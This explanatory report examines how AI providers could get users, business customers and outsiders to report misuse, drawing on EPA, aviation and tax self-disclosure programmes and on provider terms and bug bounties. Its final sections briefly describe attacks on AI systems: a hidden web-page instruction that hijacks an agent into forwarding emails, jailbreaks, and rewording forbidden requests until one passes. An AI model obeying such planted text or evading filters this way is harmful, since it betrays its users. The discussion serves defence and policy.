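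If the penalty for confessing is close to zero, even people who have done nothing wrong may confess. Friehe's model rules this out by requiring the penalty, r, to be at least as large as the sanction an innocent person can expect through error. Suppose a novelist would lose $500 if the provider banned her. If there is a 10% chance that it reviews her account and a 5% chance that the reviewer then mistakes her murder scene for a threat, her expected loss is $2.50. She might confess to a violation if the penalty for doing so were less than $2.50. Thousands of such confessions would slow down the review of real violations.

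### Paying people to confess

A reward makes r negative, which gives even users who don't want the prohibited output a reason to break the rules. Suppose a provider gives a free month worth $20 to anyone who admits a violation. A user who has no use for a phishing email can ask for one, report himself and collect the free month. If he can open new accounts cheaply, he can repeat this every day.

Kaplow and Shavell's working paper suggests that enforcement could be improved by rewarding people who did no harm and people whom an examination shows to have told the truth. A provider could apply this idea by checking a random sample of accounts and rewarding users whose statements about their own use were accurate. That would be safer than paying for confessions, provided that admitting a violation still left users worse off than not committing one.

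False excuses could be a problem even without a reward. If a provider forgave every user who said someone had hijacked his account, violators would soon learn to say so. Before forgiving anyone, the provider could check whether the offending chats came from an unfamiliar device or country. A careful violator could fake those signs, but he would have to do it before breaking the rule, so it would be too late for most people who thought of the excuse only after receiving a warning.

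## What self-disclosure programmes have achieved

In the 1990s, the brewer Coors paid for an audit of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and learned that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which sought more than $1 million in fines for a problem its officials would never have found. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how such cases led to calls for regulators to go easier on companies that investigate themselves. Regulators have since tried such leniency with many kinds of rule-breaker, which has produced some evidence of who confesses and what happens afterwards.

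### The terms of the Audit Policy

Researchers have studied one of these programmes in particular, the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which dates from 1995. An EPA fine usually has two parts. One depends on the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back what the company gained from it, such as the price of a filter it didn't buy. Under the EPA's current terms, a company pays none of the gravity part if it meets nine conditions:

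1. It found the violation through an audit or a compliance system.
2. It was not doing monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found out anyway.
5. It repaired the damage, in most cases within 60 days.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
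8. The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and broke no court order or settlement.
9. It cooperated with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition except the first still avoids 75% of the part of the penalty based on the violation's gravity. Whether or not the company meets the first condition, the EPA can collect what it gained from the violation. The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions.

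These terms address several of the problems with leniency described earlier. A company can't keep committing and confessing the same violation, or count on keeping the profit from it.

More than 10,000 companies and other organisations disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Additional Internal Controls Would Improve the EPA's System for Electronic Disclosure* (2022). The EPA received about 300 disclosures a year before it opened an online portal in December 2015, and almost twice as many afterwards. Even so, one EPA employee told the inspectors that few companies used the portal relative to the number the agency regulates.

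### What companies confessed to

Pfaff and colleagues read the files of companies that used the policy between 1994 and 1999, and compared them with the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17% of those the EPA had found itself. Many of the other ordinary cases involved companies that had released pollution or broken the terms of a permit.

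The disclosed violations also appear to have been less serious. Their average fine before any discount was $5,674, compared with $17,800 in cases the EPA handled internally and $527,236 in those it took to court. The gap remained among violations of the same rule. For example, companies that had failed to file a form on toxic chemicals faced an average fine of $13,103 if they disclosed the failure and $19,845 if the EPA found it and handled the case internally.

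The EPA considers GTE, a telephone company, one of its success stories. GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. In 511 of these, it had failed to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries filled with sulphuric acid. These were paperwork violations, but a fire crew would want to know about the acid before entering a building. The disclosure also drew attention to the same problem at other companies. Soon afterwards, ten more telecommunications companies reached an agreement with the EPA covering 1,300 violations.

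Pfaff and colleagues suggest that the way the EPA calculates fines may explain why companies mostly confess to paperwork violations. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that reflects gravity, and p the chance that the EPA finds the violation by itself. A company that confesses pays F·(1 − x), and one that stays silent pays p·F on average. Confessing is therefore cheaper when

*x > 1 − p*

This is Kaplow and Shavell's condition for confessing, r ≤ p·s, applied to a fine with two parts. The decision depends on the share of the fine the EPA will forgive, not on the fine's size. GTE had gained only $52,264 from its violations, while the gravity part, which the EPA would forgive, was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. Confessing therefore made financial sense if GTE thought the EPA had more than about a 2% chance of finding out. For a hypothetical factory that saved $600,000 by not buying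 a filter and faces a gravity penalty of $400,000, that chance would have to be more than 60%.

There is little evidence for this explanation because the files rarely list the two parts of the fine separately. They do so for seven cases besides GTE's, and in five of those the company's gain was 2% of the fine or less.

Companies may also have kept quiet about pollution because neighbours could use a disclosure against them in court. Some may have confessed to trivial violations to distract the EPA from serious ones, in which case the policy could do harm by using up investigators' time. Pfaff and colleagues could not tell which explanation mattered most. The pattern seems to have lasted, since more than half of the violations disclosed up to 2020 were breaches of the reporting rules of a single law on chemical hazards.

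### Whether inspections make companies confess

If companies disclose violations because they fear discovery, more inspections should lead to more disclosures. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, summarise their companion study, *Coerced Confessions*, which found that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if the EPA had recently inspected or prosecuted them, or had included them in a campaign urging companies to check their own compliance. In one such campaign, the EPA wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to put things right "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections".

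Other data seem to contradict this. One study compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 that the EPA had caught breaking the law. It found no evidence that inspections or enforcement led to more disclosure. Large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones.

The choice of comparison group may explain the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors had recently visited 20% of all companies but 60% of those that disclosed. Comparing disclosers with all companies would then suggest that inspections encourage disclosure. But inspections are also one of the main ways the EPA catches companies. If inspectors had also visited 60% of the companies it caught, comparing disclosers with those companies would show no effect, even if inspections had prompted many of the disclosures.

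Toffel and Short also cite research by Stretesky and Gabriel that partly avoids this problem. They too compared companies that disclosed violations with companies that regulators had caught, in this case under the Clean Air Act, but Stretesky and Gabriel looked at inspections across each company's industry and region. Companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to disclose. The threat of inspection probably encourages companies to disclose violations, although none of these studies assigned inspections at random.

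The EPA may soon provide another test of whether self-reporting depends on enforcement. In December 2025, its enforcement office issued a memo that *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026) describes as putting compliance ahead of "prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement". The office also plans to promote self-reporting and audits, according to Winston & Strawn's *Compliance First*. If companies expect fewer inspections as a result, they may have less reason to report themselves, even if the EPA encourages them to.

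For the same reason, an AI provider can't use self-reports as a cheap replacement for detection.

### Whether companies behaved better afterwards

Self-disclosure is more useful if the company also stops breaking the rules. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) examined whether this happened at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed a violation with about 19,300 that had not. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years.

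The researchers then counted unusual releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from a ruptured tank, for up to five years. They also counted inspections. The table gives the change at facilities that disclosed, relative to similar ones that didn't.

| | All facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual toxic releases | −20% | −23% | No clear change |
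| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No clear change |

The fall in releases amounted to about one fewer every three years at the average facility. Facilities with clean records may have done better because they were more skilled at managing risks, since an audit is of little use to a company that can't fix the problems it finds. But the difference between the two groups could also be partly due to chance. Releases fell by an estimated 7% at facilities with recent violations too, and the statistical evidence that the groups differed was weak.

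Toffel and Short's 2007 version looked at compliance instead. After a facility disclosed a violation, the odds that an inspection would find nothing wrong more than doubled. Because about 85% of all inspections already found nothing, doubling the odds would raise that share only to about 92%. Inspectors may also have written up fewer of the violations they saw at companies they had come to trust. The data on toxic releases avoid this problem, but they depend on companies reporting their own releases honestly.

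The final version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), found that facilities that disclosed their own violations improved both their compliance and environmental performance. It concluded that the EPA had been right to inspect them less.

Other evidence is less favourable. Among 178 facilities in the chemical industry, those that used the Audit Policy had much the same trend in toxic emissions afterwards as those that didn't. Formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction in emissions. This is compatible with Toffel and Short's result, because their data covered unusual releases and the chemical industry data covered emissions in general. An audit may find a corroded tank before it leaks without changing what the facility emits on a normal day, much of which is legal.

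It is also unclear whether disclosing caused the improvement. A company that has just hired a competent environmental manager may both disclose an old violation and have fewer leaks, and matching companies on their past records can't rule this out. The cause matters little to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, because disclosure is a useful sign either way, but it matters more to an AI provider deciding whether to offer leniency, since the offer might only attract users who would have behaved well anyway.

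Companies also took a risk by disclosing, because they could not be sure how the EPA would react. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag", and one inspector said a company that had made one mistake was probably making others. The fall in inspections suggests that most inspectors were less suspicious, at least of companies with clean records.

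### How much leniency is too much

American states have their own laws on self-disclosure, and some are far more generous than the Audit Policy. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared the effects of these laws on toxic pollution and government inspections, using data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003.

Laws that offered limited immunity from penalties and laws that kept the findings of a company's audit out of court tended to reduce both pollution and inspections. Laws that offered sweeping immunity increased both. Guerrero and Innes explain that companies have less reason to prevent pollution if they can escape any penalty by reporting it, and that governments then inspect them more to compensate.

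States chose whether to adopt these laws, and those that offer sweeping immunity may also be friendlier to industry in other ways. Guerrero and Innes controlled for lasting differences between states and for some political and economic changes, but they could not control for everything. Still, their results fit the theory that reducing penalties for self-reporting helps up to a point, beyond which it encourages violations.

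### What happens when nobody checks

A self-disclosure programme also needs staff to read what people disclose. In the simplest cases, the EPA's portal automatically sends the company a notice that it owes no penalty. In other cases, it sends an acknowledgement, and EPA staff are supposed to look for signs of a crime or an immediate danger.

Five of the EPA's ten regional offices told the agency's Office of Inspector General that they did not check self-disclosures for serious concerns. One had no access to the portal, another lacked the resources, and two thought headquarters was doing it. The EPA had refused a penalty discount because of a serious concern fewer than 12 times in 25 years. One of those cases involved a hazardous release that forced the surrounding community to evacuate. Serious cases may be that rare, but the low count is weak evidence of it if half the offices aren't checking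 for them.

The inspectors also tried to count the companies that had used the portal more than once, but couldn't because its data did not clearly separate one disclosure from the next. This made the rule against repeat violations hard to enforce. The EPA also had no measures of whether the portal improved compliance, though it agreed to develop some by September 2023.

An AI provider could easily make the same mistakes. Sending an automatic reply that forgives a first violation takes little effort, but when a user confesses to making a fake nude of a classmate, someone still has to read the confession, because the classmate may need help that day.

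### Pilots who report to someone else

Aviation has dealt with pilots' fear of confessing by having them report to an organisation that can't punish them. In 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its Aviation Safety Reporting Program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA soon began receiving the reports instead.

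NASA removes names and other identifying details from a pilot's report before sharing what it has learned, and sends the pilot a dated receipt. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, for instance from an air traffic controller, it can still record the violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days.

This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and if the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA can pass reports about them to the authorities.

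An honest pilot therefore risks almost nothing by reporting. A report doesn't make the FAA more likely to find out about a mistake, and it protects the pilot if the FAA does. In the terms used earlier, the penalty for confessing and the added scrutiny are both close to zero. The FAA gives up some penalties and in return learns about mistakes that other pilots might repeat.

It is harder to say how many accidents the programme has prevented. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of its overall effectiveness. The number of reports doesn't measure effectiveness, because it rises both when pilots become more willing to report and when they make more mistakes.

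AI providers could use a similar arrangement for accidental violations and near misses. Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet and notices just before printing that it gives a child's dose ten times too high. An independent body could collect such cases from several providers, remove the names and tell all the providers about the error. This would not help with a fake nude, because nobody can act on it without knowing which account made it.

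### Taxpayers with hidden accounts

Pilots mostly confess to unintentional mistakes, but Americans who hid money in foreign banks had usually done so on purpose. Many of them confessed when their chance of getting caught suddenly rose. In 2009, the Swiss bank UBS agreed to give the US government details of thousands of accounts. The same year, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offered to let people with undeclared accounts avoid prosecution if they paid the tax they owed, with interest and penalties, plus 20% of the highest balance in the account. The IRS later raised this share.

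People caught deliberately hiding an account faced a much larger penalty, up to half the balance for each year. Someone who had hidden $1 million for three years might pay $200,000 by confessing or $1.5 million if caught, besides the tax. Confessing made sense if the chance of detection was above about 13%. Few people would have thought detection that likely while Swiss banks kept their customers' names secret.

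By the time the IRS announced in 2018 that it would end the programme, about 56,000 taxpayers had used it or its predecessors and paid $11.1 billion. Around 18,000 came forward in 2011, but 600 did in 2017. The IRS gave this decline as one reason for closing the programme.

Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used tax records to estimate that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose foreign accounts worth about $100 billion. Most of them did so outside the official programmes, by starting to list the accounts on their forms without admitting that they should have done so before.

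This is even easier for chatbot users, who can stop breaking the rules without filling in any form. If a provider announced better detection together with an amnesty, it might receive very few confessions while violations fell sharply, so it would need to measure both.

### Children who give a false age

Many online services ask new users to declare their age, which is a kind of self-report made before any violation, but this works badly. In 2022, Ofcom found that about a third of UK children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an account that listed them as an adult. Some had probably never claimed to be 18, because a child who signs up at eight and claims to be 13 will be listed as 18 five years later.

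Children have a strong incentive to lie about their age, because an honest answer would shut them out of the service and usually nobody checks. Services have therefore begun to estimate age by other means. In January 2026, OpenAI started rolling out a system that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active. Adults whom it wrongly treats as children can prove their age, for example with a selfie. Such systems make mistakes and collect more personal data, but children can no longer get past them just by entering a false date of birth.

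### What the successes have in common

The programmes that worked best had four things in common, and most individual chatbot users lack at least one of them.

| Condition | Where it held | Individual chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers can't easily start again under another name | Factories, pilots, taxpayers | Only those who can't easily replace their account |
| Someone else might reveal the violation | Inspectors, air traffic controllers, banks | Some, when a classifier or a victim might |
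| The reward for confessing is published in advance | All three programmes | Not for ChatGPT users |
| Confessing costs less than staying silent | Paperwork violations, pilots' mistakes, accounts at exposed banks | Mainly people who broke a rule by accident |

A provider could meet the third condition within a week by publishing its terms, most of which it could borrow from the Audit Policy. It would need to think more about the policy's exclusion of serious harm. If a boy who shared a fake nude expects no credit for admitting it, he has less reason to say where he sent it. The provider could instead promise that helping to remove the copies would count in his favour, without promising that he could keep his account.

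The other conditions are harder for a provider to change without inconveniencing honest users. Business customers already come closer to meeting all four, because they have contracts, a reputation to protect and employees who might talk.

Even a well-designed scheme would probably attract mostly reports of minor violations, as the Audit Policy did. For example, a shop might admit that it forgot to tell customers its chatbot was an AI, which Anthropic's rules require it to do. The shop could easily fix this, and if 50 shops admitted the same thing, Anthropic would learn that its instructions were unclear.

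## Business customers and open-weight models: where the provider sees least

Many people who use an AI model have no account with its provider. Suppose a small company sells a letter-writing app that runs on one of OpenAI's models, and one of its 5,000 subscribers uses it to write fake invoices. The company has his email address and card details. OpenAI's contract is with the company, so OpenAI may see his requests without knowing who sent them, or even that one person sent them all.

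Middlemen such as OpenRouter, which passes requests from apps to many providers, can make this even harder. OpenRouter warns that if an app doesn't label its users, all its requests reach the provider under one identity, and a block triggered by one person can affect the whole account.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers a partial solution: the app attaches a code called a safety identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address, so that OpenAI can link one person's requests without learning their name. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, Anthropic and Meta can also use such codes to act against one user instead of a whole team. But OpenAI doesn't require the codes, and each app creates its own, so a fraudster who moves to another app may look like a new person.

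### What the provider can still check

Some contracts also limit what the provider stores. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company keeps no prompts or answers from eligible customers after processing a request, and its staff can't review them. Software still checks each request as it arrives. OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that it can review and report them.

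Checking requests one at a time misses some misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days so its software can look for such patterns. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers, but real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

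On Google's cloud, storage depends on both the model and the contract. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that Google uses classifiers to look for misuse of its AI services, and that it may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this storage by default. But when these customers use Claude Fable or GPT Astra through Google, it stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days unless the model's provider approves an exemption. Google may therefore store more of these customers' data when they use its competitors' models than when they use most of Google's own.

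OpenAI and Anthropic are now developing systems that look for patterns while leaving the data under the customer's control. In OpenAI's system, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected violation. The customer gets the full alert and can choose whether to share the content with OpenAI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which alerts go directly to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

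This could make reviews more accurate. If an alert shows a bank employee trying stolen passwords, the bank's security team can find out whether it was an authorised test. But neither company's announcement requires the customer to report what it finds, so the provider might never learn that the customer confirmed a violation its software had detected.

### What the contracts require

The commercial terms make customers responsible for their users, but the reports they require from customers are mostly about unauthorized access. The OpenAI terms in the table date from May 2025. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The Google terms come from an undated copy published by the reseller Carahsoft.

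| Provider | Responsibility for users | What the customer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer and users "may only use the Services in compliance" with the rules | An account it believes is compromised or under attack |
| OpenAI | Customer "will not permit End Users" to break OpenAI's policies | "unauthorized access to the Account or the Services" |
| Google | Customer must "ensure" that users comply | "any unauthorized use of, or access to, the Services" |

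Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer must also answer reasonable requests for information about its compliance, but it has no duty to report a user's violation unprompted. OpenAI's May 2025 terms contain no such duty either, although OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend a user and can suspend the user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly.

Google's broader term, "unauthorized use," could include a subscriber writing fake invoices, but a customer could argue that it means use by people who shouldn't have access. Mistral AI more clearly requires customers to report content they identify as violating its policy.

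The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements also don't require customers to monitor their users. Google's requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent and stop unauthorised use, which would be difficult without some monitoring. OpenAI goes further in its advice to developers than in its contract, suggesting that they give users an easy way to report problems and have a person read the reports. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also advises developers to prepare to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC or a local hotline. These reports go to the developer or the authorities, so OpenAI may not learn of them.

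People who review Claude's output in high-risk uses can also report problems. Anthropic requires, for example, that a qualified person review an app's personal medical advice before anyone receives it. A nurse who corrects the same wrong dose five times has found a flaw that may affect other clinics. Anthropic invites reports of harmful answers but doesn't require her to send one. If she uses Claude through a Team or Enterprise plan, the plan's owner may have switched off her feedback buttons. She could still email Anthropic, but she would have to describe the problem herself and might need her employer's permission to share patient data.

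### Why a customer might ban a user and say nothing

A business customer can lose a tool its staff depend on, as well as a contract and its reputation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* describes how 60 employees of a company called Belo lost access after an unspecified violation. According to the article, the only way to contact Anthropic was a web form. A company that hears of such a case may supervise its staff more closely, but it may also be afraid to tell Anthropic what it finds.

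Suppose the letter-writing company earns $240 a year from the fraudster and would lose $20,000 if OpenAI suspended its account. If ignoring him carries a 5% risk of suspension, the expected loss is $1,000, so the company is better off banning him. Reporting him as well might cost $50 in staff time and draw attention to the company's weak checks. The cheapest choice is to ban him without reporting him, which leaves him free to subscribe to another app that uses the same model.

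The calculation changes if OpenAI has kept the banned user's old requests. Suppose those requests leave the company with a 2% risk of suspension, at an expected cost of $400. If OpenAI promised not to suspend customers who promptly reported such users, spending $50 on a report would be worthwhile. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have no old requests to find, so the promise would be worth much less.

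Safety identifiers can make it less risky for business customers to report their users. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation that doesn't use them can lose all its access over suspicious activity. If the organisation does use them, OpenAI may instead suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. These rules cover cyber misuse that OpenAI detects itself, but OpenAI could extend the same treatment to customers who report a user.

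Liability gives customers another reason not to report violations. If someone paid a fake invoice made with a customer's app and sued Anthropic, the customer would generally have to defend Anthropic and cover the cost. Anthropic's terms limit most other liability to 12 months of fees, but not this kind. The customer would owe the money whether or not it had reported the user, but a written report could help prove what it knew and when. Customers may also have duties of confidentiality. A law firm, for instance, may not be free to send a provider the client documents that would show what an employee did.

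A provider could overcome some of this reluctance by requiring customers to say how they resolved each serious alert. A customer couldn't avoid this duty by not looking for violations, because it would already have received the alert. From answers as short as "confirmed, user banned" or "authorised security test", the provider could judge how accurate its alerts were without seeing the prompts, though it would have to trust those answers.

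### When the law requires a report

The EU's AI Act will require some businesses to report problems even if their contracts don't. Article 26(5) applies to organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Act calls these organisations deployers. They must:

- monitor the system according to its instructions
- inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
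- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These reports may not reach the company that made the model. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model and sells it to a supermarket chain. Under the Act, the software firm is normally the provider of the hiring tool, so the supermarket must report to that firm. OpenAI may hear about the problem only if the firm passes it on.

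Article 73 then requires the provider of the high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authorities as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Businesses don't have to follow Article 26(5) yet. The EU planned to apply most rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. Amendments proposed in 2025 and agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 concerns the same systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

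Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, providers should tell businesses and users where to report such incidents. A customer's report could therefore alert a provider to an incident it must report to the AI Office.

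None of these duties covers ordinary violations of a usage policy. The letter-writing app isn't a high-risk system, so the company wouldn't have to report the fake invoices under Article 26(5).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers of the largest models must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

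The public can use this channel for very few of the problems chatbot users encounter. The law covers cases such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or developers lose control of a model. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A fake nude or a dangerous answer to one teenager wouldn't normally qualify. The law also doesn't require the state to pass a public report to the model's developer, so someone who wants the developer to act may need to contact it too.

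### Models that run on the user's own machine

A provider may see nothing of how people use its open-weight model. It publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download and run the model. The provider can't scan those users' requests or close an account. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, comes with a usage policy. The policy says "Please report any violation" and gives an email address for reporting misuse, along with separate channels for harmful outputs and security flaws. This is a request, and the policy sets no penalty for failing to report.

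The licence also requires businesses that offer products built on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama", for example on a website or in the product's documentation. This may help witnesses, because a customer who gets a dangerous answer can then find out whose model produced it. Anthropic's rules don't guarantee this for Claude. The requirement is unlikely to help people who receive scam emails, because a scammer running Llama at home probably won't add the label.

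If Meta learns of a violation, it can end the user's licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. This is a real threat to a company that sells a product openly, but it means little to an anonymous user because Meta can't check whether he has deleted the model.

Even a public violation can be hard to stop. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. The researchers had described the tool in a published paper, so it could be discovered without access to their computers. Meta said the Chinese army was not authorised to use its models, but it had no technical way to take back a model the researchers had already downloaded.

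The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard free software licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the model as long as copies include the copyright and licence notice. The licence doesn't prohibit particular uses or mention reporting. Someone who uses R1 to write fake invoices may be committing fraud but isn't breaking the licence, so DeepSeek couldn't end that person's licence on those grounds.

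A report to the developer can still be useful if another company is involved. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the model on their own computers and can close a customer's account. If someone publishes a version of Llama retrained to make fake nudes, Meta can ask the website that offers it to take it down. Removal makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

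A woman who finds a fake nude of herself usually can't tell whether it was made with a hosted model or with an open-weight model on someone's own computer. She would do better to report it first to the website showing the image, which can remove it without knowing which model made it. If she is being threatened or blackmailed, she should also go to the police, who may be able to identify the person responsible.

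## Paying outsiders to report flaws in AI systems

Most of the witnesses described so far gain little by reporting, and some risk losing an account or a job. A bug bounty pays them to report flaws in the product, as long as they can prove what they found.

A company first publishes a scope, which lists the products people may test and the flaws the company will pay for. Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence hidden in a web page makes an AI agent (a model that can act on its user's behalf) forward the user's emails to a stranger. She repeats the attack on her own accounts, writes down the steps and submits them, often through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

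Reviewers then check that the flaw is in scope and new, and follow her steps to see whether the emails leak again. If they do, the company rates how serious the flaw is, pays her accordingly and fixes it. She may publish her findings afterwards if the rules allow.

Reviewers can work quickly when a report comes with instructions for testing it. OpenAI opened its first bounty, for security flaws, in April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI initially took two hours on average to confirm or reject a report. It now allows itself 10 business days for ordinary user reports in the UK.

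Many AI companies do not pay outsiders to report flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 40% ran a bounty programme, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying for them, 8% gave little more than a contact address, and 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

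At first, OpenAI's bug bounty did not cover the behaviour of its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as saying that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty". OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form because specialists had to do a lot of research to investigate them.

On March 25, 2026, the company opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI (2026), it covers three main areas:

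- **Agents:** an attacker's text that hijacks someone else's agent, or an agent that does something else that could plausibly cause material harm
- **Company secrets:** answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, such as information related to how its models reason
- **Accounts:** ways to get around suspensions, bans or limits on automated use.

OpenAI's highest reward is $7,500. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a researcher must both report a severe flaw that others can consistently reproduce and recommend clear steps for dealing with it to earn that amount. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

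The programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make the model use rude language or give information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and can be fixed with specific steps. The dangerous answers that CCDH's researchers got while posing as a 13-year-old would probably have to qualify under this exception. They could certainly lead to harm, but it is less clear that specific steps would fix them.

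So far the new safety programme has paid for very few reports. The older security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between 2023 and the new one's launch, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A few days after the launch, DIGIT found that the safety programme had rewarded two reports, at an average of $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the total was six by mid-2026 and that the recent average had fallen to $250, the minimum payment.

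The post suggests three explanations: OpenAI's products may already be robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. It considers the first the most likely. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Rejecting 494 of 500 reports, for example, would mean something very different from receiving only ten.

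The same post describes the programmes that Anthropic and Google were running in 2026. The table sets them beside OpenAI's.

| Programme | Who can take part | What it mainly pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | The public | Harmful agents, leaked company secrets, ways around bans | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology campaign | Approved experts | Bypasses of safeguards | $25,000 |
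| Anthropic, model safety | Approved experts | Bypasses of safeguards | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | The public | Harmful agents, leaked user data, stolen models | $20,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their largest safety rewards for jailbreaks through private programmes, although OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks. The private programmes reward techniques that work across many dangerous questions, mainly about biology. Participants must have relevant experience and sign a confidentiality agreement. These requirements make sense for flaws that would be dangerous if misused, but they exclude talented amateurs without a track record.

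Anthropic's top reward has more than doubled in two years. It was $15,000 in August 2024, and the forum post gives $25,000 for May 2025 and $35,000 for 2026. Bypasses may have become harder to find, or the company may be more worried about them. Anthropic also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people come across on social media or forums, but according to the forum post, it did not explicitly offer money for reports sent through its public form.

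Google's public programme excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Many other companies do the same. Piao and colleagues counted how often companies' policies explicitly included or excluded each kind of AI flaw:

| Flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that the model treats as instructions) | 10 | 4 |
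| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to pay for problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. They exclude other problems on the grounds that, for example, the model is behaving as expected, the flaw has no demonstrable impact on security, or nobody can reproduce it reliably. Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is true when someone gets the model to swear, but someone who uses a jailbreak to write fraudulent emails can harm other people.

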